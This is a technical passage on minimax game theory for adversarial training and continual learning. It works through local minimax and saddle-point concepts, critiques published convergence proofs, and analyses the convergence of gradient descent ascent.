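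For the objective −θ² + 5θδ − δ², both f_θθ and f_δδ are −2 and f_θδ is 5. The Schur complement is −2 + 25/2 = 10.5, so the origin is a local minimax point, although it is not a saddle point because that would require f_θθ ≥ 0. If the learner moves to θ = 0.2 and the adversary stays at δ = 0, the objective falls from 0 to −0.04. However, the adversary's best reply, δ = 0.5, raises it to 0.21.

Jiang and Chen work this example out on the square [−1, 1]². The worst-case value Φ(θ) is 5.25θ² up to |θ| = 0.4. Beyond that, the adversary is at the edge of its range and Φ(θ) = −θ² + 5|θ| − 1, which keeps rising with |θ|. So the origin is also the global minimax point, with value 0. If the adversary had to commit first, its best choice would be δ = 0, and the learner would move to 1 or −1, giving a value of −1. A gap between these two values appears on every smaller square around the origin, so the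 origin is not a local saddle point.

Zhang and colleagues prove that in quadratic games like this one, every local minimax point is also a global one when the moves are unlimited, but they warn against treating such games as typical. A quadratic game also has a saddle point whenever each order of play has a solution. The cost θ⁴/4 − θ²/2 + θδ has a solution for each order of play but no saddle point. If the learner commits first, it chooses θ = 0 and the value is 0. If the adversary commits first, it chooses δ = 0, the learner replies with 1 or −1, and the value is −1/4.

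The Schur complement does not exist when f_δδ has no inverse. For example, all the second derivatives of −θ⁴ + 4θ²δ² − δ⁴ are zero at the origin, but the origin is still a local minimax point because the best reply δ = ±√2 θ gives a cost of 3θ⁴. A cost that is linear in δ, such as Krishnan and Balaprakash's H as written, has f_δδ = 0 everywhere.

For such cases, Zhang and colleagues start with first-order effects. At the origin of −θ² + θδ³, f_θθ is −2, but Φ_ε(θ) = ε³|θ| − θ² rises in both directions with slope ε³, so the curvature does not matter there. They apply second-order conditions only in what they call critical directions, where Φ_ε has zero slope for every small ε.

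Φ is an ordinary cost function, so it can have saddle points of its own, and a learner that follows only its gradient may stop at one. The Schur complement also helps with these points. Luo and colleagues assume that every pair has a gradient of at least a certain size, a Schur complement with a clearly negative eigenvalue, or a local minimax point nearby. Under this assumption, any point where Φ is nearly flat and has almost no downward curvature is close to a local minimax point.

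### When the global solution is not a local one

In ordinary minimisation, every global minimum is also a local minimum. Games do not have this property, as the second and third costs in the table show.

| Cost and allowed moves | Both gradients zero | Global minimax points | Local minimax points | Local saddle points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −θ² + 5θδ − δ², both in [−1, 1] | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | None |
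| 0.2θδ − cos δ, θ in [−1, 1], δ in [−2π, 2π] | (0, 0) | (0, π) and (0, −π) | (−1, 2.94) and (1, −2.94) | (−1, 2.94) and (1, −2.94) |
| (θ − δ)², both in [−1, 1] | Every pair with θ = δ | (0, 1) and (0, −1) | None | None |

Jin and colleagues use the second cost to show that a global minimax point need not be stationary. At θ = 0 the cost is −cos δ, so the adversary has two equally good replies, π and −π, and the value is 1. The adversary prefers the reply near π when θ is positive and the one near −π when θ is negative. The worst-case cost therefore rises in both directions, roughly as 1 + 0.63|θ|, with a sharp corner at zero. The gradient in θ at (0, π) is 0.2π ≈ 0.63, which matches the slope on only the positive side of that corner. A gradient method that starts at (0, π) would therefore lower θ and move away from this global solution.

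Both gradients vanish only at (0, 0), where δ minimizes −cos δ even though the adversary is trying to maximize the cost. Any local saddle point must therefore lie on the boundary. At θ = −1, the adversary has a local best reply where sin δ = 0.2 and cos δ is negative, which gives δ ≈ 2.94. With δ fixed there, the cost increases with θ, so the learner stays at its lower limit. The pair (−1, 2.94) is therefore a local saddle point, with a cost of about 0.39. However, the adversary's best reply overall to θ = −1 is δ ≈ −3.34, which gives a cost of 1.65, whereas choosing θ = 0 would have limited the learner's worst-case cost to 1. A local solution protects the learner only against replies near δ*, and a stronger attack may exist farther away.

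When the players are more strongly coupled, even these edge solutions disappear. Jiang and Chen find that θδ − cos δ with δ in [−5, 5] has no local minimax point.

In the third game, the adversary tries to get as far from the learner as possible. The learner's worst-case loss is (1 + |θ|)², which is smallest at θ = 0, so the min-max value is 1. If the adversary committed first, the learner would copy its move and have zero loss, so the max-min value is 0. Because the two values differ, there is no global saddle point.

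There is no local saddle point either. The cost curves upward in δ, so the adversary's local best replies lie only at the ends of its range. If δ = 1, the learner moves towards 1, and once it arrives, the adversary gains by moving away. The same happens at −1. This argument also rules out a local minimax point, because the learner still gains by moving closer to 1 when the adversary can reply only with small changes near δ = 1. Every pair with θ = δ is stationary but gives the adversary its lowest possible payoff.

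Both games have two best replies at the learner's optimal θ. Jiang and Chen prove that, for a Lipschitz cost (one whose steepness is bounded) on bounded sets, the global minimax point is also a local one if the adversary has a single best reply to every θ near θ*, so no such mismatch can arise. In −θ² + 5θδ − δ², for example, the only best reply to any θ near the origin is δ = 2.5θ.

### Local saddles as a stricter kind of minimax point

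Every local saddle point is a local minimax point, but the saddle condition is stricter. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the region in which θ* minimizes Φ_ε. At a local minimax point, θ* is a local minimum of Φ_ε for every small ε, but this region may shrink with ε. They call the point uniformly local minimax if the same region works for a whole sequence of ε tending to zero.

For −θ² + 5θδ − δ², the origin minimises Φ_ε only among θ with |θ| up to about 4.79ε. This limit is 0.48 when the adversary can move up to 0.1, and 0.048 when it can move up to 0.01. Because the limit shrinks to zero with ε, the origin is not uniformly local minimax. For θ² − δ², Φ_ε is θ² for every ε, so the origin minimises it over all θ and is uniformly local minimax.

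Zhang and colleagues prove that if f is continuous in δ, the uniformly local minimax points are exactly the local saddle points. One direction follows from fixing a θ in the common region and letting ε shrink. The inequality f(θ*, δ*) ≤ Φ_ε(θ) holds for every ε in the sequence, and Φ_ε(θ) approaches f(θ, δ*) because the adversary can change δ less and less. In the limit it can't reply at all, which is the assumption behind a saddle point. The other direction holds because Φ_ε(θ) ≥ f(θ, δ*), and f(θ, δ*) ≥ f(θ*, δ*) at a local saddle point.

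Continuity is needed here. Suppose the cost is −θ² when δ = δ* and θ² for every other δ. Then Φ_ε(θ) = θ² for every ε > 0, because the adversary can raise the cost to θ² by moving δ slightly away from δ*. This makes (0, δ*) uniformly local minimax. But it is not a saddle point, because if δ stays fixed at δ*, the learner can lower the cost by moving θ away from 0.

A saddle point is therefore a stronger condition than a learner needs if it expects the adversary to reply, because it requires θ* to remain the best choice even against an adversary that barely responds.

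### When a saddle point must exist

Sion's minimax theorem guarantees a saddle point for continuous convex-concave costs on closed, bounded and convex sets. Without these conditions, a saddle point may not exist. The cost (θ − δ)² is convex in both θ and δ, and it has no saddle point. The cost f = θ is convex-concave, but if θ can be any real number, the learner can always lower the cost by decreasing θ, so there is no saddle point.

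In a convex-concave game, the local concepts also agree. Zhang and colleagues show that, away from the boundary, a pair is a saddle point exactly when both gradients are zero, and exactly when it is a local minimax point. But adversarial training is rarely convex-concave. Even training a linear classifier with logistic loss is not, because the loss is convex rather than concave in the perturbation.

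A game without a saddle point can gain one if the players randomise. A pure strategy is a single move, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over moves. The expected value of f is linear in each player's distribution, so it is both convex and concave in each, whatever the shape of f. Jin and colleagues cite a theorem of Glicksberg that any continuous game on closed and bounded sets has a saddle point in mixed strategies. The order in which the players commit then doesn't matter, as long as they announce only their distributions and not the moves drawn from them.

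In the game (θ − δ)², let the adversary play 1 and −1 with equal odds. The learner's expected cost is

½(θ − 1)² + ½(θ + 1)² = θ² + 1,

which is lowest at θ = 0. Against θ = 0 the adversary gets δ², so both 1 and −1 are best replies. Neither player gains by changing, and the value is 1. The learner does not need to randomise here, because the cost is convex in θ and the average of several values of θ does at least as well as a random draw among them. If the two perturbations were simulated tasks, the learner would train one model on both at once instead of chasing whichever is currently worse.

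When the objective f is not convex in θ, the learner may also have to randomise, which means keeping several models. Jin and colleagues show that if the steepness of f is bounded, the learner can come within ε of the mixed value by drawing from N parameter vectors with equal probability. It is enough for N to grow in proportion to the number of variables the adversary controls and, apart from a logarithmic factor, to 1/ε². Under this bound, halving the error requires roughly four times as many models, which would take substantial computing resources for large networks.

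### Mixed equilibria in adversarial classification

Glicksberg's theorem does not directly cover classification errors, because the error jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, and the set of network parameters may not be bounded. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) handles this case, starting with a small example. Half of the inputs have label −1 and lie at x = 0. The other half have label +1 and lie at −1 or 1 with equal probability. The adversary may move each input by up to 1. One of the two classifiers outputs +1 only for x < −½, and the other only for x > ½.

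Without an attack, each classifier gets a quarter of the inputs wrong. Under attack, each gets all of them wrong. The adversary moves the inputs with label +1 to 0, where both classifiers answer −1, and moves the inputs at 0 to the side where the classifier answers +1. Now suppose the learner uses the left classifier with probability p and the right one otherwise. An input moved from 0 can fool only one of them, so the error rate is

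½ + ½ max(p, 1 − p).

It is lowest at p = ½, where it equals ¾. If the adversary always moved the inputs right from 0, the learner could switch to the left classifier and cut the error rate to ½. The adversary can prevent this by choosing the side with a coin toss, and then neither player gains by changing strategy.

This equilibrium depends on the learner having only these two classifiers. A third classifier that always answers +1 gets exactly half of the inputs wrong, whatever the adversary does. The adversary can guarantee an error rate of at least ½ by moving every input to 0, where the labels are evenly split. These two strategies form a saddle point without randomising. Similarly, *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) describes deterministic classifiers that minimise the error rate under attack in two-class problems, obtained by thresholding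 a suitable function of the input at ½. How much a learner gains from randomising therefore depends on which classifiers its model can represent.

Meunier and colleagues' general theorem requires a bounded, non-negative loss that is upper semi-continuous in the input, which the 0/1 error of a continuous network satisfies. If both players may randomise, the min-max and max-min values are equal. The adversary has an optimal strategy, but the learner may only be able to approach its own, so the theorem guarantees equilibria up to any chosen error. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) builds on these results to derive an exact mixed equilibrium for a slightly different version of the game. An adversary that knows the mixture of classifiers always has a best reply that moves each input to a single point. It needs to randomise only when it must commit before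 seeing the mixture.

*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) shows that for any finite set of classifiers, including neural networks, the error rate under attack is a convex, piecewise-linear function of the mixing probabilities. The V-shaped error rate in the example is a special case. Choosing the best probabilities is therefore a convex problem once the worst perturbations are known, but finding those perturbations remains hard.

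*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) avoids that search by listing a finite number of existing attacks and defences. Their payoffs form a table, from which linear programming finds the equilibrium in polynomial time. The guarantee covers only the attacks in the table, so a new attack could do better.

In all these games, the adversary chooses its perturbation before the learner draws a classifier. If the adversary saw the draw first, it would attack only that classifier, and the error rate in the two-classifier example would return to 1.

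## Whether the continual-learning game has a stable balance point

Krishnan and Balaprakash state that their game has a balance point for every task and that gradient play reaches it. Their proof establishes neither claim, because it finds a good move for each player separately without showing that the two moves are good against each other. A task may still have a balance point, and a fairly simple extra condition would guarantee one. Even then, the point will usually move when a new task arrives.

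### What the theorems state

Theorem 1 states that H has at least one local saddle point (θ*, δ*) for each task. Theorem 2, on stability, states that play reaches (θ*, δ*) if the adversary moves first by gradient ascent and the learner then moves by gradient descent. The proofs use five lemmas.

| Lemma | Held fixed | Stated conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Any θ | Gradient ascent on δ converges to a maximiser of H |
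| 3 | Any δ | Gradient descent on θ converges to a local minimiser of H |
| 4 | θ* from Lemma 3 | δ* does at least as well for the adversary as any other δ |
| 5 | δ* from Lemma 2 | θ* does at least as well for the learner as any other θ |
| 6 | Nothing | The union of the two neighbourhoods is not empty |

Theorem 1 uses Lemma 6 to combine the adversary's half of the saddle-point condition, from Lemma 4, with the learner's half, from Lemma 5. The paper lists three assumptions: the size of the gradient is bounded and always positive, the cost is bounded and differentiable, and the step size tends to zero.

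They acknowledge that the result is local. The neighbourhoods apply to one task, and a new task shifts the inputs and therefore the balance point, so the learner has to find a new one each time. They would prefer a balance point that does not depend on the task, but that would require learning how the point moves, which they leave outside the paper. Another option is to keep separate parameters for every task, but they think this would take too many resources when there are many tasks.

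The problems lie in the lemmas themselves. The objections below come from checking the published proofs step by step.

### The adversary's search

In Lemma 2 the adversary takes the step

δ_{i+1} = δ_i + α_i ∇_δ H / ‖∇_δ H‖²,

where α_i is the step size. Putting this into a first-order expansion of H cancels the gradient, so each step raises H by exactly α_i. Since α_i tends to zero, so do the changes in H, and Krishnan and Balaprakash conclude that H has converged to a maximum.

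But the changes vanish because the steps do, wherever the adversary is. Suppose H = δ, the adversary may choose any δ between −5 and 5, and it starts at 0. With steps of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, δ approaches 1, far from the maximum at 5. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on also tend to zero, but their sum is infinite, and they carry δ past 5 on the 83rd step. The adversary then needs a rule for staying within the allowed range, which the lemma does not include. A bounded cost can keep rising by α_i only if the step sizes have a finite sum, so the lemma describes either a search that may stop anywhere or one that reaches the edge of the allowed set.

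The assumption that the gradient is always positive also puts any maximum on the edge of the allowed set, since the gradient is zero at a maximum inside it. This fits H as written, which is linear in δ, but not the picture of a player who climbs to a peak inside the set and rests there. Gradient clipping, the paper's suggested way to satisfy the assumption, only limits large gradients and does not keep small ones away from zero.

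The computable expression that replaces H in practice can curve in δ and have interior peaks. Near a peak, this step rule fails because the step length, α_i divided by the length of the gradient, grows as the gradient shrinks. For example, if the cost is −½δ², with δ = 0.1 and α_i = 0.1, the gradient is −0.1 and the step is −1, which moves the adversary to δ = −0.9. The cost falls from −0.005 to −0.405, although by Lemma 2 it should rise by 0.1.

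### The learner's search

Lemma 3 starts from ordinary gradient descent, for which a first-order expansion gives a change in H of −α_i ‖∇_θ H‖². If the proof stopped there, it would show that small steps lower the cost wherever the gradient is not zero. Instead it replaces ∇_θ H with the gradient of the computable expression from Proposition 2, which has three parts:

(β_k − 2) ∇J_k(θ) + ∇J_k(θ′) + ∇J_k^δ(θ).

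The proof treats this as an upper bound on ∇_θ H because the expression is supposed to be an upper bound on H. But bounding a function does not bound its slope. For example, the constant 1 is an upper bound on sin θ, but at θ = 0 the slope of sin θ is 1, which is greater than the constant's slope of 0.

The next step bounds the squared length of the sum, which for any three vectors is at most three times the sum of their squared lengths. Because this term has a minus sign in front, the bound limits how much H can fall. Krishnan and Balaprakash instead treat it as a guarantee that H falls by at least that much. They then substitute upper limits on the gradients, which reverses the inequality again, and conclude that H drops by at least α_i B for a positive constant B.

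The one-parameter model with one old and one new sample shows what goes wrong. With the adversary's reply held fixed, the computable expression was 0.74θ² − 0.52θ + 0.68, which is lowest at θ ≈ 0.351. There the three parts of the gradient are about 0.595, −0.214 and −0.381. They sum to zero, so gradient descent changes neither θ nor the cost. But three times the sum of their squares is 1.63, so according to the proof the next step should lower the cost by at least 1.63α_i.

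If the cost fell as much as the lemma states, a learner using steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on would lower it without limit, which contradicts the assumption that the cost is bounded. The correct version of the lemma is weaker. For a smooth, bounded cost, descent with small enough steps whose sum is infinite brings the gradient arbitrarily close to zero at some steps. The learner may then be near a local minimum, a flat region or a saddle point of its own cost.

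### Two good moves that do not fit together

Even with both lemmas repaired, Theorem 1 would not follow. One neighbourhood contains every δ paired with θ*, and the other contains every θ paired with δ*. When each player controls one number, these neighbourhoods are a horizontal and a vertical line. Their union is never empty, and they always cross at (θ*, δ*). Lemma 6 therefore holds for every game, including those with no saddle point.

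The theorem requires (θ*, δ*) to be a maximum over δ when θ is fixed at θ*, and a minimum over θ when δ is fixed at δ*. Lemma 2 finds a best δ for a given θ, and Lemma 3 finds a best θ for a given δ. Lemmas 4 and 5 call these results δ* and θ*, which assumes that each is a best response to the other.

The game (θ − δ)², where θ and δ each range from −1 to 1, has no saddle point, but the procedure in Theorem 2 still produces a pair (θ, δ). Suppose play starts at θ = 0.5 and δ = 0.

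1. The adversary climbs away from the learner to δ = −1, which raises the cost from 0.25 to 2.25.
2. The learner descends to θ = −1, and the cost falls to 0.

Both gradients are now zero, so play stops. But the adversary is at its worst possible point, since any move away from −1 would increase the objective. Theorem 2 does not address whether δ* is still a good reply after the learner has moved.

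The example also shows why the order of moves matters. In min_θ max_δ H(θ, δ) the learner commits first, but in the proof of Theorem 2 the adversary commits first, and the learner then minimises fully against a fixed perturbation. In the example the learner ends with a measured cost of 0, but its choice has a worst-case cost of Φ(−1) = 4. Choosing θ = 0 would have limited the worst case to 1. The paper's algorithm is less exposed to this problem because the two players alternate over many batches, but the proof does not cover that alternation.

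A defender of the theorem could reply that this stopping point has a zero gradient, which the assumptions forbid. Adding a second perturbation to an earlier example, θ⁴/4 − θ²/2 + θδ, gives a cost that respects them and is linear in δ, as H is:

θ⁴/4 − θ²/2 + θδ₁ + δ₂,

with θ between −2 and 2 and both perturbations between −1 and 1. The adversary's gradient is (θ, 1), which is never zero. The adversary always sets δ₂ to 1, so only δ₁ is in question.

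- If δ₁ is strictly between its limits, it is a best reply only when θ = 0. But at θ = 0 the learner's cost either slopes or has a local maximum, so the learner gains by moving.
- If δ₁ = 1, it is a best reply only when θ is zero or positive. The learner's slope is then θ³ − θ + 1, which is positive for all such θ, so the learner gains by lowering θ.
- If δ₁ = −1, the same argument holds with the signs reversed.

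No pair of learner and adversary choices meets the conditions for a local saddle point, so this game has none. If the learner had a second parameter that was added to the cost, the learner's gradient would never reach zero either, but the game would still have no local saddle point.

Krishnan and Balaprakash also cite their experiment on scrambled digits as support. They introduced six tasks, one every 300 updates, and plotted the terms of H. The curves jumped when tasks 1, 3, 4 and 6 arrived and then returned to zero, while tasks 2 and 5 caused no jump. They explain the flat stretches by saying that similar tasks should not change the solution, though it is not obvious why two random scramblings would resemble the earlier ones more than the other four did. The return to zero shows that training settled after each jump, but the curves would do the same at any stationary point, because both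 players stop moving there. Identifying a saddle point would have required holding θ at its final value and searching for a better δ, then doing the reverse.

### What would make the theorems true

The most familiar fix is to add the convex-concave conditions of Sion's theorem. H is linear in δ and therefore already concave in it, so the only obstacle is the convexity condition on the learner's side, which neural networks do not satisfy.

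Another fix, which is local, suits this game better. Suppose δ* is at a corner of the adversary's budget, and every coordinate of the adversary's gradient there is nonzero and points outward. If the gradient is continuous, a small change in θ cannot reverse these signs, so the same corner remains the best nearby reply. If θ* is also a local minimum of H(θ, δ*), the pair is a local saddle point. It is also stable if the cost curves upward around θ* and the steps are small, because the adversary's updates return δ to the corner after a small displacement, and the learner then faces an ordinary minimisation.

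Such a pair may not exist. In the last counterexample, the learner responds to the corner δ₁ = 1 by moving to θ ≈ −1.32, where the adversary prefers δ₁ = −1. But a researcher could approximately check the condition after training by inspecting the signs of the adversary's gradient and the curvature of the learner's cost. It would also help to require that the step sizes sum to infinity as well as converge to zero.

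Another option is to look for a global minimax point instead of a saddle point, since a global minimax point exists even without convexity. In the counterexample, it is at θ = 0, where the worst-case cost is lowest, and the pair (θ, δ₁) = (0, 0) is also a local minimax point.

### What the graph paper adds

Raghavan and Balaprakash took this last route in their 2023 paper on sequences of graphs. They assume that the gradients are bounded and do not change too abruptly, and they cite the definition of a local minimax point from the literature. Their own version of the definition is much weaker. It asks for two differences in expected cost to be small:

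- the difference between H(θ*, δ*) and H(θ*, δ), for δ near δ*;
- the difference between H(θ*, δ*) and the largest H(θ, δ) the adversary can reach, for θ near θ*.

The definition takes absolute values, so it does not depend on which cost is higher and no longer ensures that δ* is a good move for the adversary or θ* a good move for the learner. It requires only that the cost vary little nearby, which is true around every point of a smooth function if the tolerance is large enough.

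The tolerance in Theorem 4.4, the existence theorem, is very large because it contains a term of at least G²/2, where G is an upper limit on the learner's gradient. This term does not shrink as the neighbourhood does. For (θ − δ)² with both players between −1 and 1, the gradient can reach 4, so the tolerance for the second difference is above 8. The cost never exceeds 4 anywhere on the square, so every pair passes the second test. The point (0, 0), where the adversary has its lowest possible payoff, also passes the first test, because moving δ by 0.1 changes the cost by 0.01 and the tolerance is more than 0.015.

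The theorem proves so little because its proof never uses the fact that δ* maximises or θ* minimises anything. The proof combines a smoothness bound with limits on the average and variance of the gradients. Raghavan and Balaprakash also assume that both players start close to an equilibrium, which presupposes that one exists.

The paper makes more progress on convergence. Theorem 4.5 holds θ fixed while the adversary takes ζ ascent steps of size α/√ζ. As ζ grows, the steps shrink but their total, α√ζ, increases, a property the 2021 lemma lacked. According to the theorem, the smallest expected squared gradient over these steps falls in proportion to 1/√ζ. The proof omits a term for the adversary's initial distance from its maximum, but that distance is bounded, so restoring the term doesn't change the rate.

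A small gradient shows only that the adversary is near a stationary point, which may not be a maximum. The proof also doesn't cover the edge of the budget, where the adversary can be at its maximum even when the gradient isn't small.

Theorem 4.6 is the corresponding result for the learner, who takes ρ descent steps while the adversary keeps replying. Under the theorem, the gradient is supposed to converge to zero in proportion to 1/√ρ. However, two terms in the printed bound grow in proportion to √ρ, because they have ρ in the numerator and roughly √ρ in the denominator. One would shrink if the adversary's replies became exact quickly enough. The other depends on the batch size, the dataset size and the gradient limits, none of which improves with more steps. The bound therefore cannot show that the gradient shrinks, though this does not mean that the real gradient grows.

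The paper describes the equilibrium as approximate. It claims that play reaches a ball around a local equilibrium, and that the size of the ball depends on the batch size, the step size, the amount of stored data and the number of updates. This is more cautious than claiming that the gradient goes to zero, but the theorems establish neither claim.

As evidence of stability, Raghavan and Balaprakash trained 1,000 models with different settings and random starting weights on each of two graph-classification datasets. They scored each model as 100 minus a measure of forgetting.

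| Dataset | Best | Mean and standard deviation | Worst | Trained on all tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutag | 94 | 83 ± 6.1 | 68 | 93 |
| Proteins | 66 | 56 ± 7 | 40 | 66 |

The best models matched joint training, but the worst scored about 25 points lower. The settings also came from a search that had already favoured good ones. The experiment measures how much the score depends on the settings, which is a different kind of stability from the theorem's. A model could score well from many starting points without settling at an equilibrium.

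### A balance point that moves

These results all concern a single task. The effect of adding tasks is easier to see in the one-parameter model, where the best compromise between the two samples was θ = 0.5, with a total loss of 0.5. If a third task has input 1 and target 0, the best θ moves to 1/3 and the lowest total loss rises to 0.67. If its target is 0.5 instead, the best θ and the lowest loss stay the same.

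So the best compromise generally moves, but not always. The 2021 paper's conclusion that no balance point can be valid for all tasks is too strong. In the toy model of lions and cats, θ = (1, 2) had zero loss on both tasks, so a learner that started there could stay there when the cat task was added.

Chakraborty and Raghavan tried to turn this movement into a general law. Their "balance point" is the solution of the lifetime minimisation problem, with no adversary, so it is not a saddle point. They describe its quality by a quantity they call effective model capacity. Let ε_k be the lowest cost J_k that the model can reach after k tasks, and let F_k be the largest of ε_1, …, ε_k. The capacity at task k is

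C_k = F_k + F_{k+1} + … + F_K,

where K is the last task. The name is confusing, because a capacity of zero is perfect and a high capacity means that the model represents its tasks badly.

Their Theorem 1 bounds C_k − C_{k+1} from below by the sum of two products: the gradient with respect to the weights times the change in the weights, and the gradient with respect to the data times the change in the data. In Theorem 2, they assume that both gradients and the change between tasks stay above fixed positive sizes, and conclude that the total change in capacity diverges as tasks accumulate, with or without a regularisation penalty. In Theorem 3, they reach the same conclusion from a constant change in the tasks, without assumptions about the weight updates. They take this to mean that even slightly different tasks will eventually make the model unusable.

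The derivation drops a minus sign. It first shows that C_{k+1} − C_k is at most a certain positive amount. Multiplying by −1 should give a negative lower bound on C_k − C_{k+1}, but the next line keeps the amount positive. The correct negative bound would add no information, since C_k − C_{k+1} equals F_k by definition and F_k cannot be negative.

The resulting theorem also conflicts with the paper's definitions. The paper's task weights keep J_k bounded, say by 1. Then no F_k exceeds 1, and C_k − C_K is at most K − k. But the proof gives a lower bound on the same difference that grows with (K − k)². If the constant factor is 0.01 and k = 1, the lower bound exceeds the upper bound after about a hundred tasks, so the assumptions cannot all continue to hold.

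Another step treats an upper bound on the gradient as a lower bound, the same kind of reversal as in Lemma 3 of the 2021 paper. As a result, adding a regularisation penalty increases the predicted deterioration, although it slowed deterioration in the experiments.

Even a correct proof of divergence would show little, because C_k can diverge when nothing gets worse. If the first task leaves a cost of 0.01, every later F_k is at least 0.01, since F_k is a running maximum. After a thousand tasks C_1 is at least 10, even if every task was a copy of the first. Chakraborty and Raghavan propose training under the constraint that C_k − C_{k+1} stays below a fixed threshold, but the running maximum limits this remedy too. The difference is F_k, so a single hard task could violate the constraint permanently.

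### What the experiments measured

Chakraborty and Raghavan also ran four experiments. They estimated capacity from the forgetting cost that training reached, which is an upper bound on the lowest possible cost.

In the cleanest experiment, a small feed-forward network learned twenty tasks made of sine waves. Each task raised the amplitude and frequency by a fixed shift of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001. Each sequence ran ten times, with 500 passes over the data per task. The cost jumped when a task arrived and then fell as the network trained. Larger shifts led to more deterioration, even with replay. A regularisation penalty helped at every size of shift, but at 0.1 the capacity measure still rose quickly. Since the experiment changed little besides the size of the shift, it is good evidence that faster-changing tasks are harder to retain.

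The results for a convolutional network were milder. It learned ten classes of handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset, one class at a time, and training looked stable throughout. However, the paper reports that the weight updates gradually became larger, and that the cost was higher at step 3,000 than at step 2,000 and higher still at step 4,000. A graph network then learned ten synthetic tasks for 500 steps each. Its largest weight updates coincided with the largest changes in the features of the graphs, and the jumps grew as tasks accumulated.

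The language models, with 8 million and 134 million parameters, trained on about 50 billion tokens at each of four stages. Their costs rose overall, but not at every stage. Without replay, the smaller model's cost fell when it moved on to code, then rose for papers and books. On books, the version with replay ended with a lower cost than the version without.

Chakraborty and Raghavan trained on the collections in only one order, so a rise in loss could partly reflect that some kinds of text are harder to predict than others. Their comparison with joint training is more informative. A model of the same size trained on all four collections mixed together had a lower loss on separate validation text than either sequential version, after about the same number of tokens (roughly 200 billion). At least part of the deterioration therefore came from learning the collections in sequence, not from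 the network's limited capacity.

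## Why gradient steps cycle, and what makes them converge

Gradient descent ascent can fail even when a game has a saddle point and the players start close to it. A simple example is f = θδ, whose only saddle point is (0, 0). From (1, 0), the adversary raises δ. Once δ is positive, the learner lowers θ, and once θ is negative, the adversary lowers δ again, so the pair circles the saddle point without getting closer to it.

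If both players use step size α, one simultaneous step takes (θ, δ) to (θ − αδ, δ + αθ). The cross terms cancel in the new squared distance from the origin:

(θ − αδ)² + (δ + αθ)² = (1 + α²)(θ² + δ²).

With α = 0.1, every step multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 1.01. Players who start at distance 1 from the origin are about 1.64 away after 100 steps and have circled it about one and a half times. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, use this calculation to show that the method diverges here for every positive step size.

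Smaller steps do not help because each step is at right angles to the line from the origin to the current pair. The step therefore runs along the tangent of a circle around the origin and, however small, ends outside that circle. The players would stay on the circle only in continuous time, the limit of infinitely small steps.

### Reading stability from eigenvalues

A similar calculation works near a stationary point of any smooth game. The joint update is a dynamical system, meaning a fixed rule that turns the current pair into the next one. Let e be the difference between the current pair and the stationary point. Close to that point the gradients are approximately linear in e, so

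e_{k+1} ≈ (I + αM) e_k.

I is the identity matrix, which leaves e unchanged. M is the Jacobian of the players' directions of movement, which describes how each direction changes when either variable changes. Its first row is (−f_θθ, −f_θδ) and its second is (τf_δθ, τf_δδ), where τ is the timescale ratio.

The eigenvalues of M show what repeated steps do. If λ is an eigenvalue, each step multiplies the matching part of the error by 1 + αλ. A complex pair of eigenvalues describes a rotation combined with growth or shrinkage. The error shrinks if |1 + αλ| < 1, which means

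α < −2 Re(λ) / |λ|²,

where Re(λ) is the real part of λ. No positive step size meets this condition unless Re(λ) is negative. A stationary point therefore attracts nearby pairs under small enough steps if every eigenvalue of M has a negative real part, and repels almost all of them if any has a positive one.

For θδ, the eigenvalues are i and −i, which have zero real part. The squared magnitude of 1 + 0.1i is 1.01, the factor found above.

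The linear approximation holds only near the stationary point. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, derive the same limit on the step size and warn that the region from which the method converges may be arbitrarily small.

### Lyapunov functions

Another way to prove convergence is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the solution, positive everywhere else, and decreasing at every step. An analyst can then prove that play approaches the solution without working out the path it takes.

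The squared distance to the solution is a natural first candidate for a Lyapunov function. For θ² − δ² with α = 0.1, it is one, because each simultaneous step multiplies both θ and δ by 0.8 and hence the squared distance by 0.64. For θδ, simultaneous steps increase the squared distance, so it is not a Lyapunov function for that method, but changing the steps can make it one.

### Alternating, extragradient and optimistic steps

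With alternating steps, the adversary responds to the learner's new parameters instead of the old ones. In the game θδ, this keeps θ² + δ² − αθδ exactly constant, so the players no longer spiral outwards, but they don't converge to the origin either. Starting from (1, 0) with α = 0.1, their distance from the origin stays between about 0.98 and 1.03.

Their average position does approach the origin, because points spread around a loop largely cancel out. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) extends this to games in which each player chooses probabilities over a finite list of moves. It measures error by the duality gap, the total that the two players could gain by switching to best replies. If some equilibrium gives every move a positive probability, the duality gap of the average under alternating steps falls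 in proportion to 1/T after T steps. The paper's numerical worst-case calculations suggest that simultaneous steps achieve only 1/√T.

Averaging parameters from several stages of training is safe when the objective is convex in θ, but with a neural network it may give a worse network than any of those averaged. Keeping the final parameters is usually preferable, which is why theorists study last-iterate convergence.

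The extragradient method, which Korpelevich proposed in 1976, converges for θδ. Both players take a trial step, compute the gradients there, and then apply them from the starting point. From (1, 0) with α = 0.1, the trial point is (1, 0.1). The gradients there lower θ by 0.01 and raise δ by 0.1, so the real step ends at (0.99, 0.1), and the squared distance from the origin falls from 1 to 0.9901. Every later step multiplies the squared distance by the same factor, 1 − α² + α⁴. The distance shrinks because the trial point is slightly further around the circle, so the update direction computed there points slightly inward from the starting point.

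This method needs two gradient computations per step. The optimistic method avoids the second one by remembering the previous gradient:

θ_{k+1} = θ_k − 2α ∇_θ f(θ_k, δ_k) + α ∇_θ f(θ_{k−1}, δ_{k−1}).

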